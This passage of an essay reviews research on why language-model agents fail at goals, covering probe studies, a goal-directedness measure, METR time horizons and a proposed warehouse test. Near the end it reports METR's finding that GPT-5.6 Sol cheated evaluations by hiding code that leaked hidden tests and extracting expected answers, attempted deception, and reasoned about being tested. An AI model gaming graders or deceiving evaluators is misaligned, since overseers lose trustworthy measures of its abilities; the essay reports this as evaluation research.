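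False beliefs could also explain wasted moves. To look for them, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network that reads information from a model's internal activity. They used it to estimate what the model took each square to be, then assembled the estimates into a map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right if this map were accurate. The figure was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in the densest mazes.

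This doesn't show that false beliefs caused 57.9% of the mistakes. On an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four possible moves are correct, so some mistakes would match an inaccurate map by chance. The probe's map also leaves out information the model used. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of the model's moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded one. If the decoded map were exactly what the model believed, the model's moves should fit that map better than they fit the real grid. The researchers think the decoded map fits worse partly because they reduced a blurred picture of the goal's location to a single square.

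### Choosing a blocked direction

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied what the model does when it has the right information. They used gpt-oss-20b again, on one 9-by-9 grid with a key, a locked door and a goal, and analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. Before each decision, the model's input showed the whole grid and whether it had the key, but not its earlier moves.

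They used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its situation, and used its choices to estimate how much it valued each situation it could move to. Given those beliefs and values, the belief-action gap is the expected value of the best available action minus the expected value of the action the model took. In an invented example, the probe gives a probability of 0.8 that the model believes it is at square X and 0.2 that it believes it is at square Y. Going right is worth 1 at X and 0 at Y, while going up is worth 0 at X and 1 at Y. The expected value is therefore 0.8 for going right and 0.2 for going up, so if the model goes up, the gap is 0.6.

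The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. In situations that the probe hadn't seen in training, it identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, so reasoning didn't narrow the gap by making the model's position clearer to the probe. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the model's actions became more consistent with its beliefs, even though the decoded beliefs became less precise.

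The size of the gap depends on the estimated values, which are a weak point. In new situations, they predicted the model's action 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The gap may have narrowed partly because the estimates fitted the model's choices better after reasoning.

The clearest cases don't depend on those estimates. In three decisions, the model chose to move into a wall, even though it correctly answered in a separate question that this direction was blocked. The mistakes therefore probably weren't due to a lack of information about the wall. But the question may have drawn out information the model didn't use when it chose its move, and three cases can't show how common such failures are.

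Okcu and colleagues also followed 1,276 decisions while the model reasoned, stopping it at intervals to see which move it favoured. It typically settled on its final choice about halfway through, after switching an average of six times. They asked it about its surroundings before and after 682 of the switches. At least one answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only 14 of them, so most switches didn't come from correcting or making a mistake about the grid.

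The model's written reasoning strongly affected its choice. When researchers gave the model a grid from one decision and part of its reasoning from another, it assigned a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the grid. When they instead added a sentence saying that its second choice was correct, it switched in every case where its confidence in its eventual choice was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that confidence was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed its choice only 9.6% of the time.

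These results leave open several explanations for a wasted move. The model may have failed to use what it had represented, or it may have followed faulty reasoning. The first is closer to a lack of ability than to a lack of aim, as when a person who wants to reach a door sees a chair in the way and still walks into it.

### Does the stated situation govern the action?

Many language model agents keep written records of their reasons, memories and constraints. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, changed these records and checked whether the agent's action changed too, to test whether the records control what the agent does.

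The agent had six possible responses, including choosing option A, choosing option B, vetoing and deferring. Before each run, Jia worked out which response should follow from the record and kept this answer out of the prompt. In some runs, he removed the decisive part of the record or replaced it with the decisive part of a record about another event. In others, he added an irrelevant cue.

Removing the decisive part of the record cut the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, from 99.8% to 3.7%. In a smaller experiment, two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-max, chose correctly every time when they saw either the full record or only its decisive part. When they saw only the surrounding description, they were right 3.3% of the time.

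The models' actions therefore depended on this information. But in the smaller experiment, the decisive part of the record contained the code for the correct action, so a system could succeed by copying it. When the decisive part came from another event, GPT-5.4-mini still followed it 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-max 53.3%. The models may have mistaken it for information about the current event, or they may have aimed only to give the response named in the record.

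Jia uses "causal" to refer to the experimenter's changes to the prompt and makes no general claim about agency. His main experiments varied the information an agent received, but not what its actions would achieve. They could therefore show that a record was a reason why the agent chose a response, but not that the agent chose it for what it would bring about.

Jia also tested his measure outside the six-response setting. Six models tried to find which files needed changing to fix 300 real software problems. A prediction based on the models' confidence and other ordinary measures ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 87.3% of the time. Adding Jia's measure raised this to 93.5%. The main test covered only finding the right file, not repairing the program.

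### Ability and the use of it

A model that builds a bad tower of blocks may be bad at measuring blocks, or it may be good at measuring them and not bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the difference. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as:

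goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose that picking two blocks at random gives a tower 15 cm high on average. A model that used its measuring ability fully would average 17 cm, but it actually averages 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. A second model measures less accurately and could average only 16.5 cm at best. If it does so, its score is 1. Both models build equally high towers, but only the second does as well as it can. (These figures are invented.)

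In the experiments, each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and every measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. The models could take unlimited measurements. Everitt and colleagues first tested each ability separately, for instance by asking for the height of a single block. They used the results to simulate how well a model would do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and then gave it that task.

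Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but it then built a poor pair of towers without measuring again.

Long conversations can make models less accurate, so the researchers tested whether length explained the shortfall. They had the Gemini models do the separate steps one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the larger task, so length alone didn't explain it. The researchers also found from the logs that the models nearly always had the right idea of what to do. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities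 allowed.

That makes a lack of ability or understanding less likely, but the models may still have had a competing aim. Developers may have trained them to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and careful measuring takes many steps. If so, the models had the aim they were given but traded it off against another. We can't tell from a low score whether a model did this or had only a weak aim. Everitt and colleagues tested the models in March and April 2025, and current models might score very differently.

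The measure also separates goal-directedness from control. The second model in the invented example is fully goal-directed but has limited control over the height of its tower. Its success rate alone would not show how fully it used the ability it had.

### What counts as success

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, summarises an agent's ability on software tasks as a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent would succeed half the time. The 80% horizon uses an 80% success rate instead. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

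For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and the 80% horizon at about three hours. The length of task the model can handle is therefore more than five times as long if the standard is 50% success rather than 80%.

The claim that "the model can do 16-hour tasks" is incomplete without a success rate. Suppose the model's chance of success is exactly 50% on tasks that take a human 16 hours and 80% on tasks that take 3 hours. The fitted curve then implies that the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task length doubles. The model would have about a 91% chance of success on a one-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks that take a human less than four minutes. The four-minute figure relies heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

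The result also depends on which outcome counts. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

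| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do. The model succeeds on very long tasks if the outcome is "the grader accepts the answer", but only on much shorter ones if the outcome is "the model solves the task as intended". The two outcomes usually occur together, as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did in training, but the model can achieve the first without the second when the grader has a weakness it can exploit.

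A model might cheat because it can't solve the task properly, because it falsely believes the method is allowed, or because it aims at the grader's approval. METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat, which is a reason to take misunderstanding seriously. But OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get around restrictions. These are hard to explain as misunderstandings, but they don't show why the model cheated on any particular task. OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

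### Changing one thing at a time

None of these experiments separately varied the conditions, the target and what the agent's actions do. A constructed test could do so. A language model controls a robot in a simulated warehouse by typing "left", "right", "up" or "down", which normally move the robot west, east, north or south. Its instruction is to take a parcel to the red shelf, which is at the east end. There is also a blue shelf by the north wall. Once the robot succeeds reliably, the experimenter makes three changes, each in separate runs:

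1. Conditions: the experimenter rearranges the crates in some runs and moves the red shelf to the middle of the room in others. The instruction and the commands stay the same.
2. Target: the instruction names the blue shelf. The room and the commands stay the same.
3. Link between action and outcome: "left" now moves the robot east and "right" moves it west. The room and the instruction stay the same.

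The four explanations predict different patterns of failure.

| Explanation | Red shelf moved | Blue shelf named | Commands swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such aim, only a routine | Types the old commands | Types the old commands | Types the old commands and ends up in the west |
| Different aim, such as the east end | Goes to the east end | Goes to the east end | Adjusts and goes to the east end |
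| False belief | Goes where it takes the red shelf to be | Goes where it takes the blue shelf to be | Types the old commands until it learns of the swap |
| Lack of ability | Heads for the red shelf but makes errors | Heads for the blue shelf but makes errors | Tries to adjust but makes errors |

Moving the shelf can't show whether the model is following a routine or has a different aim, because either could take the robot to the east end. The CoinRun experiments left the same question open. Swapping the commands can distinguish the two: if the model switches to typing "left" and still reaches the east end, it is probably aiming to get there. For this test to work, the model must be able to find out about the swap, either from a notice or by seeing where the robot goes.

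The experimenter should vary the notice and the swap separately.

| | Commands really swapped | Commands not swapped |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice of a swap** | Should adjust at once | Should start the wrong way, then correct itself |
| **No notice** | Should start the wrong way, then correct itself | Should carry on as before |

The entries describe a model that has the aim and responds to the effects of its commands. A model that only reacts to the notice will keep going the wrong way when the notice is false. A model that doesn't respond to where the robot goes won't recover from an unannounced swap.

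The wall cases show that a model can answer correctly and still choose a blocked direction, so asking it where the shelf is isn't enough to find a false belief. The experimenter should also correct the supposed mistake and see whether the robot's route changes. To test ability, the experimenter can ask for a single step, such as moving one square east after the swap. If the model can do every step separately but not the whole delivery, it may be failing to combine them or not using its full ability. Everitt and colleagues' measure would help to show how much of its ability it used.

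Some successes will be accidents. Suppose the robot reaches the moved red shelf in 20 runs out of 100. If the shelf is in the middle of the only wide aisle, a robot heading for the east end might bump into it that often anyway. The experimenter can estimate the accidental rate by removing the shelf and counting how often the robot crosses the spot where the shelf stood. If it does so in 18 runs out of 100, the 20 successes are very weak evidence that the model was aiming for the shelf.

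The record of commands matters as well as the robot's final position, because the three robots at the bolted door all failed to deliver their parcels but behaved very differently.

A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment. The experimenter should therefore mix the changed runs in with ordinary deliveries and announce a swapped command in the same form as the warehouse's everyday messages.
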